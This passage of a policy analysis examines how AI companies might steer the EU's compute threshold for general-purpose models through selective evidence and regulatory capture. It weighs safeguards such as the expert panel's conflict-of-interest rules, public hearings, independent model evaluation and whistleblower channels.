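Companies can mislead officials with accurate but selective evidence, whether they want a higher threshold or a lower one. A company that wanted a higher threshold could send the Commission a list of old, weak models above 10^25 FLOP, such as Inflection-2, and leave out the recent strong ones. A very large developer might publicise every dangerous small model it found, because a lower threshold would impose costs on its smaller rivals, and it could easily afford those costs itself.

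The Commission could make this harder by asking every provider for the same tests, carried out by the same date. It can also fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request, while a comment in a public consultation normally carries no such risk. If the Commission intended to rely on a company's claim that models below 10^26 were harmless, it would be wise to ask for that claim again in a formal request.

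### How far to rely on industry

Regulators need developers' help to set a good threshold, because developers know how much compute they used, which new methods worked, and what their next training runs will look like. Outside researchers have to infer much of this from test scores. Consultation can also correct officials' mistakes, and may have done so in 2025, when the Commission raised its figure for general-purpose models tenfold between its consultation paper and its final guidelines.

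Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this happens because a few companies have a lot at stake in a rule, while the public's stake is spread over millions of people. AI thresholds fit this description well. Raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations could save a developer a lot of work, while each member of the public would face only a slightly different risk of disaster, and would have to understand what the unit means to object.

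Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. If the only people who can explain a training run work for the company that did it, officials may gradually come to treat the company's assumptions as facts. The lobby-register submission asks the AI Office to support international efforts to standardise how compute is measured and to avoid diverging from industry's emerging practices. This would make compliance easier and may be sensible, but it could give developers a large say in both the threshold and the method for deciding who is above it.

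On the evidence so far, regulatory capture doesn't explain the EU's threshold very well. Companies and two large governments asked for an increase, and the Commission's own outside experts recommended one, but the threshold hasn't changed. Companies may have had more success with the counting rules, which attract much less attention. If so, safeguards that apply only to formal threshold changes would miss much of the influence.

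### Safeguards

The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict. During their term, members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest, their own or a close family member's, that might reasonably seem to compromise them, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rules don't ban former employees of AI companies or stop members from joining an AI company afterwards. A ban on former employees would exclude some of the people who best understand how training works, but a waiting period before members could join a provider would deprive the panel of less expertise.

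The wording on contracts could be a problem for independent testers, whom Zenner particularly wanted, because developers often give them access to unreleased models by agreement. A strict reading would keep many of them off the panel, while a loose one would let members judge companies whose cooperation they need for their own research. Publishing the terms of these agreements, without technical details, would help outsiders decide whether a member should lead a particular task.

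Experts can also have a stake in their own ideas. If the Commission asked the panel whether a capability score should supplement the compute threshold, Hobbhahn's knowledge would be very useful, but someone who hadn't proposed such a score should probably lead the work.

The panel already has an easy way to make evidence about the threshold public. If three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a public-interest hearing with companies and other groups, and the Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions. At a hearing on 10^26, the panel could ask those in favour to name the models they want to release, and ask independent testers what those models can do. Small companies and campaign groups would also have a chance to answer claims that they might otherwise never see.

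Independent measurement would do the most to reduce officials' dependence on developers, but it is also the most expensive safeguard. The AI Office can now evaluate models itself, and it could start with a sample of those trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It could also compare developers' compute totals with cloud companies' records, where it can get them. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might expose a false total that no outside calculation could reveal, since an engineer who worked on a training run would know whether it took 9 × 10^24 FLOP or twice as much.
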